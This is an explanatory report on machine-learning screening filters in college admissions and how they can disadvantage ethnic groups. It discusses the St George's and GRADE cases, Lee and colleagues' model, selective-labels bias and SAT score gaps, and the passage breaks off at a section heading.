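# Machine-learning filters in college admissions and their effect on ethnic groups

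## Why colleges sort applications by machine, and what a first-pass filter does

Selective colleges in the United States receive many more applications than they have places, and some now use statistical models to help staff review them. A *screening model* is a statistical model that scores applications before, or alongside, full human review. A *first-pass filter* is any use of such a score at the start of review to order, flag or drop files. Most of these models learn from a college's own records of whom it admitted or how its students later performed. Those records reflect a school system in which grades, courses and test scores differ considerably between ethnic groups, so a filter could disadvantage applicants from particular groups without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends on what the model predicts, which data it uses, how its errors are distributed and what staff do with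 the result. The evidence comes mostly from the United States, and much of it from a single university.

### How a selective college reads its applications

Most American colleges admit most of their applicants. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, found that the three most competitive categories in Barron's 2019 ratings accounted for 21% of colleges and only 11% of enrollments. Machine screening matters mainly to these colleges, since a college that admits nearly everyone has little reason to rank applicants.

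Nearly all selective colleges use *holistic review*, in which people judge the whole application without a fixed formula. Readers weigh grades, courses, essays, recommendation letters, activities and the applicant's circumstances, and colleges differ in how much each of these counts. Many less famous colleges use it too. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of colleges responding to a survey by the College Board, which owns the SAT, used holistic review for at least some applicants.

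Reading applications is slow, and colleges have little time to do it. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes the 2019–20 season at an unnamed selective university. By November 1, 1,508 people had applied early, promising to enroll if admitted, and they had their answers by mid-December. Another 11,740 applied by January 2 and heard by early April. The university admitted 28.1% of the early group and 9.4% of the regular one. Each admission officer took the applications from certain regions, a larger team of outside readers helped with the first reading, and staff kept returning to the files until they had filled the year's target. Because that target is fixed, each admission leaves one fewer place for the other applicants.

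Some colleges also have two people score the same material, so that the score does not depend on one tired or eccentric reader. Virginia Tech did this with its four short essays until autumn 2025. According to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), the university had received a record 57,622 applications the year before for a class of 7,000, and a reader spends about two minutes on an essay. At that rate, two readings of every essay take roughly 15,000 hours, or nearly two full working weeks on essays alone for each of the university's 200 readers. Virginia Tech was sending out decisions later and later.

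Colleges nationally face the same pressure. *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,786,782 first-year applications from 1,527,328 people through the Common App, a shared online form for applying to many colleges at once. The House Committee on Education and Workforce quoted a lower figure of 9.4 million in September 2026, which came from Common App's *Deadline update, 2025–2026* (2026), a count that stopped at March 1 and left out newer member colleges. Since 2016–17, applications have risen 154% and applicants only 70%, because the average applicant now sends seven applications, about 50% more than before. Part of the rise comes from the Common App's growth from 701 to 1,146 member colleges over that period, since applications that once went straight to a public university in Texas, say, are now included in the total.

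The increase may be leveling off, but the volume is still high enough that admissions offices get little relief. Palmer (2026), in *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?*, reported 913,107 domestic applicants by November 1, 2026, compared with 908,867 a year earlier.

### The missing test score

Colleges were sorting applications by test score long before machine learning. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, staff used SAT and ACT scores to divide applications into Top, Middle and Bottom pools and began reading with the Top pool. Someone read every application, whatever its pool. The Top pool held 56.6% of applicants and 83.1% of those eventually admitted, so pool and admission were related, but only loosely. Underrepresented minority (URM) applicants, the Common App's term for Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, made up 8.8% of the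 Top pool but 30.0% of the admitted class, so readers clearly did not decide by pool alone.

The pandemic broke this method by closing test sites, which led colleges to go *test-optional*, letting applicants choose whether to submit scores. About 55% of Common App members required a score in 2019–20, but only 4% did in 2023–24 and 5% in 2025–26. A college cannot sort by a score that many applications lack, and Hughes and colleagues found that URM applicants, like those from poorer areas, remain less likely to report one. Test-optional policies probably also increased the number of applications. Klasik notes that early adopters saw a large increase in applications and little change in who enrolled, although over a longer period the policies appear to have raised the enrollment of minority and lower-income students.

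Lee and colleagues built their model to address this gap. They trained it on past admission decisions and left out SAT and ACT scores, to see whether the rest of the application was enough to sort applicants.

Since then, several very selective colleges have gone back to requiring tests. The College Investor dates the change to February 2024, when Dartmouth acted on a faculty study that found scores useful for identifying strong applicants, including some from lower-income high schools. Harvard and Caltech announced their return that April (Lorin, 2024, *Harvard becomes latest Ivy League school to backtrack on SAT admissions requirement*). Brown, Cornell and Stanford also did so within months of Dartmouth, and Penn followed in February 2025. Princeton will require scores for entry in fall 2028. In May 2026, Yale stopped letting applicants substitute other exam results. Columbia (2026), the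 last Ivy League holdout, will require scores from August 2027, Notre Dame for entry in fall 2028 and Vanderbilt (2026) for entry in fall 2029. Even the University of California, which disregards scores altogether, is reconsidering. The Daily Bruin's *UC's consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 of its science and engineering faculty signed a letter in May asking it to do so.

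The colleges that require test scores are prominent but few. *Overwhelming Majority of U.S. Colleges and Universities Remain ACT/SAT-Optional or Free* (2026), a tally by FairTest, which campaigns against reliance on such tests, lists 161 of 2,182 colleges as requiring scores for fall 2027, one more than the year before. Eight of the 12 "Ivy Plus" universities require them, but only 20 of the 104 colleges that admit fewer than 30% of applicants do. Missing scores are therefore no longer a reason for most Ivy Plus universities to want a learned filter, but they still are for about four in five colleges with low admission rates. The reading load remains even where scores are required, and a college that has every applicant's score can add it to the model's data.

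### One application on its way through

Joan is an invented applicant to an invented university that receives 12,000 applications and uses a model of the kind that Lee and colleagues built. She has a grade average of 3.9 and ranks 14th in a class of 310. She wants to study biology, works fifteen hours a week in a pharmacy and did not send optional test scores.

Software first turns her form into a row of numbers. Each input to the model is called a *feature*. Her grade average stays as it is. Her intended major becomes a set of columns, one per major, with a 1 under biology and a 0 under the rest. The missing scores get a placeholder, plus a 1 in a column that marks them as missing, so their absence can affect the result. The descriptions of her job and clubs become word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones. Lee and colleagues had 1,434 columns per applicant. They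 had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts or the university's own essay questions, a serious gap in a model meant to imitate holistic review.

The model is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is the grade average above 3.8? does the applicant have a fee waiver?) that ends in a small number to add or subtract. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Joan's total starts at the logarithm of the average applicant's odds of admission. If the university admitted 11.5% of past applicants, that is ln(0.115/0.885), or −2.04. If the trees together add 0.94 for Joan, her total is −1.10, which the formula 1/(1 + e^1.10) converts to a probability of 0.25. The model therefore estimates that about one in four past applicants with forms like hers got in.

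The university then ranks all 12,000 applicants by probability and divides the list into ten equal pools, or deciles. Pool 10 holds the first 1,200 applicants and Pool 9 the next 1,200, so Joan, who ranks 1,900th, is in Pool 9. Under Lee and colleagues' proposal, the officers would see her pool but not her probability of 0.25. If staff read 400 files a day, starting with Pool 10, they open Joan's on the fourth, fifth or sixth day and reach Pool 1 in the last three days of a thirty-day reading. The highest-scored share of applicants, often the top 20%, is commonly called the *top pool*, and staff read those files first. With a 20% cutoff, Joan is in the top pool by 500 places.

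### Four uses of a score

What the 0.25 does to Joan depends on how the university uses it, and public argument often runs four quite different uses together.

When a filter only orders the files, staff still read every one, starting with the highest scores. An applicant with a low score waits a few days longer, which does no other harm unless places or the readers' attention run short first. The university that Lee and colleagues studied has sorted applications by test score, and they describe the practice as common among selective colleges. There is less evidence on ordering by a machine-learned score. Lee and colleagues tested theirs only on past applications, and a Cornell-led field experiment came later.

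A filter can flag a file for a closer look based on a score or a detected pattern. Gecker reports that Stony Brook University is testing tools that summarize essays and letters so that an officer notices, for example, an illness or a death in the family, and that Georgia Tech is testing one that would identify low-income students who may not know they qualify for federal grants. Both uses are meant to help the applicant. A flag can also direct suspicion at an applicant, and Caltech's new tool, which questions applicants on video about research they have submitted, is closer to that use, though faculty review the recordings. As Gecker describes them, none of these tools relies on a predicted chance of admission.

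A college can use software to check its human scoring. A person and a machine each score the same material, and if their scores differ widely, the college brings in another person. Virginia Tech has done this with application essays since autumn 2025. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill also runs software over essays and transcripts to produce "data points" for its human evaluators, but its public statement doesn't specify how they use them.

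A filter can also be used for **dropping** applications, which means nobody reads the files below a cutoff. Joan stays in the pool if the cutoff is the top 20%, but a top-15% cutoff falls at 1,800 and she is rejected without anyone reading her file. This practice is suspected but not confirmed for first-year undergraduate applicants. When the House committee's chair asked for a federal study, the letter mentioned reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it, but named no schools. The closest recorded case is a graduate program. Lee and colleagues cite a 2014 study of computer science admissions at the University of Texas at Austin, where a model was used to reduce both reading time and the number of applications to review.

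Simple numerical rules already decide which applicants get a full reading at many less selective colleges. Among colleges that review only some or most of their applicants holistically, 82% told Bloem and colleagues that grades or class rank influence which kind of review an applicant gets. Formula-driven review is common at public colleges that admit 40% or more of applicants, but only 14% of highly selective colleges use it.

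### How many colleges do this

The claim that about half of admissions offices use AI comes from *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*, a survey that Intelligent.com, a website for comparing college programs, commissioned in September 2023. The online polling firm Pollfish surveyed 399 people who worked in education and described themselves as very knowledgeable about admissions at their own school. A fifth of them worked at private high schools. Among those in higher education, 50% said their school used AI in admissions, which included reviewing transcripts and recommendation letters and sending messages to applicants. Of all respondents whose schools used AI, 44% said it *always* made the final decision. If both figures were right, software would have made every final admissions decision at roughly a fifth of American colleges in 2023, which is very hard to believe.

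Two years later, Bloem and colleagues got a far lower number from people better placed to know. Most of their 345 respondents were vice presidents of enrollment or directors of admission. A third of the colleges used chatbots, and fewer than 5% used AI to review or analyze written application materials. Only about one in eight of the institutions that the College Board approached replied, and the answers cover 2024–25, before Virginia Tech began. The uses in the survey's summary also do not include ranking files by grades, courses and activities. A university running Joan's filter could truthfully have answered "no" about written materials. Neither survey, then, shows how many colleges use first-pass filters, and the chair of the admission practices committee at the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the use of AI is hard to gauge.

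### The 2023 ruling

Joan's university may no longer use race as a feature. In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that both universities' race-conscious admissions programs violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, a standard that also binds private colleges taking federal money. Earlier rulings had let colleges count race as one factor among many in holistic review to achieve a diverse student body. The majority found that aim too vague for a court to measure, and objected that the programs counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end date. A college may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided that it gives credit for their character or ability and not for race itself. Although the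 Court did not rule on algorithms, its decision makes it very hard to defend choosing whom to admit with a *race-aware* model, one that is given applicants' race. That leaves colleges with *race-blind* models, which may still contain *proxies*, features such as neighborhood or high school that carry some information about race.

### Three senses of disadvantage

People who say that a filter disadvantages a group can mean different things, and the same filter may disadvantage a group in one sense but not another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 of the 12,000 applicants to Joan's university belong to group A and 9,000 to group B, and that the top pool holds 2,400.

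| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| In the top pool under the old SAT sort | 270 (9%) | 2,130 (24%) |
| In the top pool under the screening model | 360 (12%) | 2,040 (23%) |
| Applicants who would do well at the university | 500 | 2,800 |
| Of these, in the model's top pool | 300 (60%) | 1,680 (60%) |

The simplest way to measure a filter's effect on different groups is to compare their *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants who pass. Here the rate is 12% for group A and 23% for group B, and the difference is called a selection-rate gap. As a result, group A makes up a quarter of the applicants but 15% of the top pool.

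A dean deciding whether to buy the model may care more about what it replaces. Group A does better under the model than under the SAT sort, with 360 people in the top pool instead of 270. But Lee and colleagues' SAT-sorted top pool, with 8.8% URM applicants, is easy to improve on, and a filter that beats it might still do worse than staff who read the files in no particular order.

Another comparison is between equally able applicants. In the table, 60% of the applicants in each group who would do well get into the top pool, so the model treats able applicants from both groups alike despite the wide gap in selection rates. If only 200 of group A's 500 able applicants had passed, their chance would have been 40%, against 60% for group B, and the charge of unfairness would be much harder to answer.

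No university has the figures for this last comparison. A university can fill in the first three rows from its own files, but the applicants it rejected never earned grades there, so nobody knows how many would have done well. Researchers therefore need a stand-in for ability, usually the past decisions of admissions staff or the grades of students who enrolled.

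## What the model is trained to predict

The developers of a screening model must choose its *target*, the outcome it learns to predict. The target is generally one of two stand-ins for ability. Some models learn from the committee's past decisions to predict whether it would have admitted an applicant. Others predict later success, such as college grades or graduation.

Joan's 0.25 came from a model trained to predict past admissions decisions, so it is at best indirect evidence of whether she would pass organic chemistry. A model trained to predict graduation might have given her 0.9, and might have ranked her well above or below 1,900th.

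The choice of what to predict matters for ethnic groups because committees care about more than later success. In Lee and colleagues' test data, legacy applicants, who have a family tie to the college, made up 3.0% of applicants and 9.1% of those admitted. A model trained on such a committee's decisions will tend to add points for the family tie whether or not legacy students earn better grades, while a model trained to predict grades should add them only if they do. Similarly, if a committee favored an ethnic group or marked it down, a model of its decisions will tend to do the same, directly if its data include race and less exactly through proxies if they don't.

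Past admissions decisions are convenient to train on because every applicant received one and the college has last year's on file by the summer. Grades and graduation are closer to what most people think admissions should reward, but the college learns them years later and only for applicants who enrolled.

### Grades exist only for those who got in

Suppose that an invented university receives 1,000 applications. Its readers see recommendation letters, which its model does not have.

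| | High grades | Lower grades |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would do well if admitted | 360 (60%) | 100 (25%) |
| Admitted | 200 | 40 |
| Of those admitted, did well | 150 (75%) | 30 (75%) |

The university never sees the second row. In its records, students with lower grades did as well as students with high grades, because the readers had picked out the few lower-grade applicants with remarkable letters. A model trained on these 240 students, without the letters, will give high school grades no weight and predict a 75% chance of doing well for all 1,000 applicants. That is too high for the high-grade applicants and far too high for the others.

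Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The outcomes, or labels, exist only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected, and those decision-makers used information the model lacks. A related problem is *range restriction*. Admitted students resemble one another, so a feature that separates strong from weak applicants in the whole pool may barely distinguish one admitted student from another.

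The resulting error can lead a model to overrate or underrate an ethnic group's applicants. If readers held a group to a higher standard, the few members who got in would be unusually strong, and a model trained on their college grades would overrate the group's other applicants. If readers held the group to a lower standard, the model would underrate its applicants relative to others. If they admitted almost nobody from the group, the model would have almost no college grades from its members to learn from.

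Tiffin, Paton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial or intelligent?*, encountered the range problem when they tried to predict which of 6,108 entrants to medical schools in the United Kingdom would pass the first two years without resitting an exam. They used school results, aptitude test scores and social background. Nearly all entrants had excellent grades and few failed. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, predicted a pass for almost everyone, identifying 99.7% of the students who passed and under 1% of those who did not. The researchers then tried boosted decision trees, the family of model that Lee and colleagues used, and added artificial records resembling the students who had failed. This model identified 32% of the students who needed a resit, but it also wrongly predicted a resit for 16% of those who passed. The features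 therefore have some predictive value even among very similar students, but not much for ranking them.

### Dawes's formula and the committee

The psychologist Robyn Dawes used both targets in *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), which compared an admissions committee's judgments of applicants with predictions from a few ordinary numbers in their files. He measured success by the ratings that faculty later gave the students, as he explained in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). Although the committee had the whole file, two of the numbers, each taken alone, predicted those ratings better than the committee did. Dawes concluded that the committee's attempt to assess other qualities "decreases rather than increases the validity of its judgments".

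He also tested a simple formula that in effect worked as a first-pass filter. It could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without screening out anyone the committee wanted. That is an excellent result if the aim is to save the committee's time.

If the committee predicts success worse than a single number does, it is not very reassuring that a formula keeps everyone the committee wanted, since some of the people it did not want may have been better. Even if such a formula keeps all of the committee's choices, it can remove far more of one ethnic group than another when grades differ between groups.

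Dawes's case against the committee is probably somewhat weaker than it looks, because faculty can only rate students who enrolled. The committee had already rejected the applicants it thought worst, so its judgments of the remaining students had less room to vary and less chance of predicting the faculty's ratings. This range restriction affects grades too, but it most affects whatever the committee actually used to select students.

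### St George's copies its own panel

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues sorted application forms, then wrote a program to do the same. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. The school tried the program alongside its human assessors in 1979, and the two sets of gradings had a 90–95% correlation, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. About a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most rejections happened during initial selection.

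The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lower scores were better, and IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, while being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications and asking him to change one candidate's details. The candidate scored 19 as a white man and would have had an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman and would have been rejected, a difference equal to the two penalties combined.

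Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that oversaw Britain's race relations law. Its report of February 1988 found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin, which would mean about 40 lost places at the usual rate of offers. A minister told Parliament that month that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

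As *A Blot on the Profession* stressed, the program introduced no new bias and reproduced what the panel was already doing. Copying the panel was still harmful, because a prejudiced assessor affects only the forms he reads, whereas the program applied the panel's typical penalty to every form. Its authority also discouraged questions. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong with it, and that when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. The program did make the discrimination provable, because it recorded the penalty as a number that investigators could read. Assessors rarely write down that they have penalized a surname.

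St George's is an especially useful case because its student body looked diverse. About 12% of its students had non-European names, more than at most other London medical schools and well above the 5% at Westminster. That count covered students taking their final exams in 1982–84, most of whom must have applied before the program took over, so it is of little use for judging the program. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives another reason why the school noticed nothing wrong. Of its non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill spare places after exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many students whom the school had passed over got the grades and entered that way. The make-up of a student body is therefore weak evidence about a filter unless one also knows who applied and how each group fared at the filter. For that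 reason, the commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national form.

### GRADE and the zero weight on ethnicity

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, but the doctoral admissions system at the University of Texas at Austin learned its rules from past decisions. Waters and Miikkulainen built the system for the computer science department, whose applications had nearly tripled since the early 1990s, and describe it in *GRADE* (2013). They trained a logistic regression on 1,467 applications from 2009–2012 to predict the committee's decisions. The training method sets the weight of any feature that adds little to zero, which left 58 of 427 features in the model. Undergraduate grades, the applicant's previous university and scores on the GRE, the standard graduate entrance test, mattered most. In recommendation letters, the words "best" and "research" raised the predicted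 chance of admission, while "good" and "class" lowered it. Applicants' statements of purpose did not improve the predictions, so the system did not use them.

Much of the later argument about GRADE concerned a feature that scored each university by how often the committee had admitted its past applicants, adjusted toward a general average when there were few. Suppose that the average is 15% and counts as much as two real applicants. A college with ten past applicants, four of them admitted, would get (0.3 + 4)/(2 + 10), or 36%. A college with ten past applicants and none admitted would get 0.3/12, or 2.5%, and its eleventh applicant would start with that low score on this feature however good she was. A separate feature sorted universities into elite, good and other, according to a survey of the department's faculty.

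In the 2013 season, GRADE gave each of 588 applicants a score out of five. Reviewers had to fully review only the 148 in the middle. For the 27 highest and 413 lowest, one reviewer quickly checked the score, looked for information the model lacked, such as publications, and did a full review only after disagreeing with the score. The committee needed 362 full reviews, or 0.62 per applicant, compared with 2.06 in 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that faculty spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549, a saving of 74%. That figure assumes that GRADE's ranking and notes also made each full review about a quarter shorter, which nobody timed under controlled conditions. Without that assumption, the saving is nearer 64%.

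The evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but rejecting everybody would have been correct 84.4% of the time. It did much better at the bottom of the list, where it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, close to what Dawes had found. But the 2013 reviewers could see GRADE's scores while they worked, and the researchers counted any score a reviewer accepted at the quick check as the reviewer's own. Some of the measured agreement therefore comes from comparing GRADE's scores with themselves. Where GRADE and the reviewers differed, GRADE tended to score applicants too low.

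The department used the system until early 2020. Few people outside had heard of it until late November that year, when Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticized it on Twitter the day before its creators were due to speak at the University of Maryland. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that race and gender could enter through other features, and that the system might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between groups. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, objected that the model had preserved whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted the value of human review, because a reviewer who knows that the algorithm gave an applicant a low score will read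 the file differently.

Miikkulainen replied in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) that the process added no bias as far as he and Waters could measure. He said few techniques for measuring bias existed in 2013. His main evidence was an experiment in which they gave the model applicants' gender and ethnic origin, and it assigned both a weight of zero. He took this to mean that reviewers had not used them.

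This evidence would probably have exposed a penalty as large as the one at St George's, but it is weaker than Miikkulainen suggests, for two reasons. First, a feature gets zero weight when it adds little to the information in the other features, so the committee could still have undervalued certain colleges and thereby the groups who attend them. Second, the method drops effects that rest on few cases. Suppose that 30 of the 1,467 past applicants were Black. At the 2013 admission rate, the committee would have admitted about five of them, or two or three if prejudice had halved their chances. That difference is easily small enough for the method to drop. Comparing scores by group, and later success by group among those admitted, would have been more informative, and the university had the records for at least some of this.

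On the day of the Maryland talk, the department tweeted that it had phased out GRADE because such systems could encode bias. A university spokesperson later said the department had dropped it because it had become too difficult to maintain.

### Lee and colleagues' copy of one admitted class

The model that Joan's university borrowed is trained to predict the same thing as GRADE, but Lee and colleagues proposed it only for sorting files, and staff would still read every one. They took 13,248 applications from 2019–20, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 2,650, of which the university had accepted 309. The old SAT sort had put 1,509 of the 2,650 in its Top pool. For a fair comparison, the researchers put the 1,509 applicants the model scored highest in its Top pool.

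| | Share of admitted applicants included | URM | Female | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| SAT Top pool | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Model's Top pool | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Same model with SAT/ACT and English test scores added | 92.6% | 20.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
| Same model without sensitive attributes | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Admitted class | | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

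A random selection of 1,509 applicants would have included 57% of those admitted, so both methods did better than chance, and the model did better than the other method. The model also left fewer admitted applicants in the Bottom pool, 4.5% against 9.7%. Adding the missing test scores barely helped, so the rest of the form was enough to imitate this committee, which is what the researchers had set out to test.

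The researchers describe the model's Top pool as matching the make-up of the admitted class. It comes closer than the SAT pool, but legacy and URM applicants still make up a smaller share of it than of the class. Converting the percentages into selection rates shows that the SAT sort put about 34% of URM applicants and 61% of everyone else into the Top pool, while the model put in about 89% and 51%, respectively.

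That reversal depended on the model having sensitive attributes, including applicants' race, sex, family income and parents' education. Without them, it put URM and other applicants into the Top pool at equal rates. The researchers removed all of these attributes at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race, unlike a later experiment at the same kind of institution.

The match shows that the model learned this committee's habits, including admitting about 21% of URM applicants and 10% of everyone else. So a dean who trusts the committee and wants the reading order to follow its judgment has a good reason to prefer the model to the SAT.

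Agreement with the committee's past decisions cannot show that those decisions were good. Franglen's program agreed with its panel almost perfectly in 1979, but it reproduced the panel's bias. Lee and colleagues also found that the share of applicants admitted from each of the model's ten pools was close to the share it had predicted, for URM applicants as well as overall. This too compares the model with the committee's decisions, not with students' later grades. If the committee had overlooked able applicants from some group, the model would have ranked similar applicants low and still scored well on all these measures.

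The match also shows little about particular ethnic groups. The URM category combines several groups, and the remainder mixes white and Asian American applicants, so a filter could favor one group over another within either category without changing the table. The researchers list this as a limitation. They also note that a committee builds a class, so admitting one cellist lowers the next cellist's chances, and a model that scores applicants one by one cannot capture this.

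Training data can also become outdated. Lee and colleagues trained and tested the model on a single season, 2019–20, when every applicant had to submit test scores, and test-optional policies have since changed who applies. More importantly, those decisions came before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, so a model trained on them today might imitate race-conscious choices that the university may no longer make. Deleting the race column would not fully solve this, because the model would still be trained to reproduce the old decisions, and training would favor any proxies for race that help it do so. Training only on decisions made since the ruling avoids that problem, though the new decisions may have faults of their own.

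Lee and colleagues suggest that a college could aim to double its admission rate in the lower pools, so that staff look harder for good applicants who do not fit the usual profile. The college would also begin to learn from these students' grades how well applicants ranked low by its filter do, a benefit the paper does not mention.

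## Grades, test scores and the gaps between groups

An admissions model can use only the information on the application form. Most of that information differs on average between ethnic groups, but by quite different amounts, so the choice of features strongly affects who reaches the top pool.

### How far apart test scores are

The SAT gives the clearest picture of the gaps between groups because about two million students in each high-school class take it. The figures below for the class of 2025 come from the College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025).

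| | Test takers | Average score | 1200 or above | 1400 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 9,237 | 874 | 7% | 1% |
| Black | 250,887 | 904 | 8% | 1% |
| Pacific Islander | 3,053 | 922 | 10% | 1% |
| Hispanic | 537,624 | 928 | 11% | 2% |
| White | 743,981 | 1077 | 30% | 7% |
| Asian | 217,459 | 1229 | 59% | 26% |

The standard deviation of all scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, was 235 points, so the 173-point gap between white and Black students equals 0.74 standard deviations. White students scored 0.63 standard deviations above Hispanic students and 0.86 above Native American students, while Asian students scored 0.65 above white students.

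These gaps change slowly, and not always in the same direction. In the College Board's *2019 SAT Suite Annual Report* (2019), white students were 181 points ahead of Black students. That gap has since narrowed by 8 points, but only because white averages fell further than Black averages. Over the same years, Asian students gained 6 points and white students lost 37, which widened the gap between them from 109 to 152. The College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students in the Class* (2026) reports that the average for the class of 2026 rose 16 points to 1045 and that every group gained, but it gives no averages by race.

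The groups rank in the same order on the ACT as on the SAT. In the class of 2022, Asian students averaged 24.7 out of 36 on the ACT, white students 21.3, Hispanic students 17.7 and Black students 16.1 (Sparks, 2022, *New Graduates’ ACT Scores Hit a 30-Year Low*). About 36% of the class of 2025 took the test, and ACT reported a national average of 19.4 for that class.

National averages depend partly on who takes the test. The Texas Education Agency notes that the national SAT figures include international students, which may well affect the Asian average most. Colorado's scores allow a cleaner comparison because the state gives the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, to its tenth graders at school. The gaps there are still large. *Colorado's PSAT and SAT 2026 scores* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that 78.9% of white and 76.1% of Asian tenth graders were proficient in reading and writing,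 compared with 45.1% of Black, 44% of Native American and 40% of Hispanic students.

Scores also rise steeply with income. In the College Board's 2025 figures, students from the poorest fifth of neighborhoods averaged 897 and those from the richest fifth 1161, a wider gap than the one between white and Black students. Black, Hispanic and Native American families are more likely to live in poorer neighborhoods, so part of the ethnic gap reflects differences in income, but the published tables do not show how much.

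### Why a higher bar widens the ratio

If two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a modest gap between their averages produces a large gap in the share of each group with top scores. On the SAT, the averages for Black and Native American students are each roughly 0.8 standard deviations below the average for white students.

| Share of the higher group above the bar | Share of the lower group above the bar | Ratio |
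|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.09% | 11 |

If two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread and their averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, a cutoff that 20% of the higher-scoring group clears is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's average. It is 1.64 above the lower-scoring group's average, so only 5% of that group clears it. A cutoff that 5% of the higher-scoring group clears is 1.64 above its average and 2.44 above the other group's, so only 0.7% of the lower-scoring group clears it.

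The ratio grows because a normal curve thins out faster the further it gets from its center. If the groups are equally large, then at a score *z* standard deviations above the higher group's average, the higher group has e^(0.8*z* + 0.32) members for each member of the lower one. This ratio is 1.4 at the average, 3.1 one standard deviation up and 6.8 two standard deviations up. Raising the cutoff excludes the scores where the groups are most evenly mixed.

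The gap between white and Black test takers on the SAT is proportionally wider at higher scores. About 30% of white and 8% of Black test takers scored 1200 or more, a ratio of nearly four. At 1400 or more, the shares are 7% and 1%, a ratio of about seven, although the true ratio could be anywhere from four to fifteen because the percentages are small and rounded. A college that shrinks its top pool from 20% of applicants to 10% will therefore usually get a less diverse pool, even if the model stays the same.

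A screening model combines many features, so its effect on each group depends on the gap in the combined score. Suppose a college screens on one feature with a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups, then adds a second feature with equal weight that is uncorrelated with the first within each group. If the groups do not differ on the second feature, the combined gap falls to 0.57, and at a cutoff that 20% of the higher-scoring group passes, 8% of the lower-scoring group passes instead of 5%. If the second feature also has a gap of 0.8, the combined gap grows to 1.13 and only 2.4% of the lower-scoring group passes. Real features are correlated, so the combined gap grows less than this, but several features with moderate gaps can still produce a larger gap than any one of them has.

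### Grades, class rank and advanced courses

Average high-school grades rank the groups in the same order as test scores. A federal study of transcripts from the class of 2009 found grade averages of 3.26 for Asian, 3.09 for white, 2.84 for Hispanic and 2.69 for Black graduates. Grades have risen since then. Grades also depend on the school, but a 3.9 from a school with few strong students and a 3.9 from a highly competitive one look identical in a model's data unless the data also describe the school.

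Class rank compares students only with others at their own school. Joan ranks 14th of 310, which puts her in the top 5% of her class whether or not her school sends many students to selective colleges. Because many American high schools enroll mostly one ethnic group, the combined top tenths of all the high schools in a state are more diverse than the state's top tenth by test score. Texas has relied on this since the late 1990s, when it began guaranteeing places at its public universities to students in the top 10% of their class. One drawback is that students with the same rank at a very strong school and a weak one may not be equally prepared. Many high schools have also stopped reporting class rank.

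Advanced courses are a sign of preparation, but students can take only what their school offers. In the US Department of Education's civil rights data for 2020–21, about 35% of high schools with high Black and Latino enrollment offered calculus, compared with 54% of those with low Black and Latino enrollment. A model that counts advanced courses will give a student a lower score because her school offers fewer of them, unless developers also give the model the number she could have taken.

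### The dispute over what scores are worth

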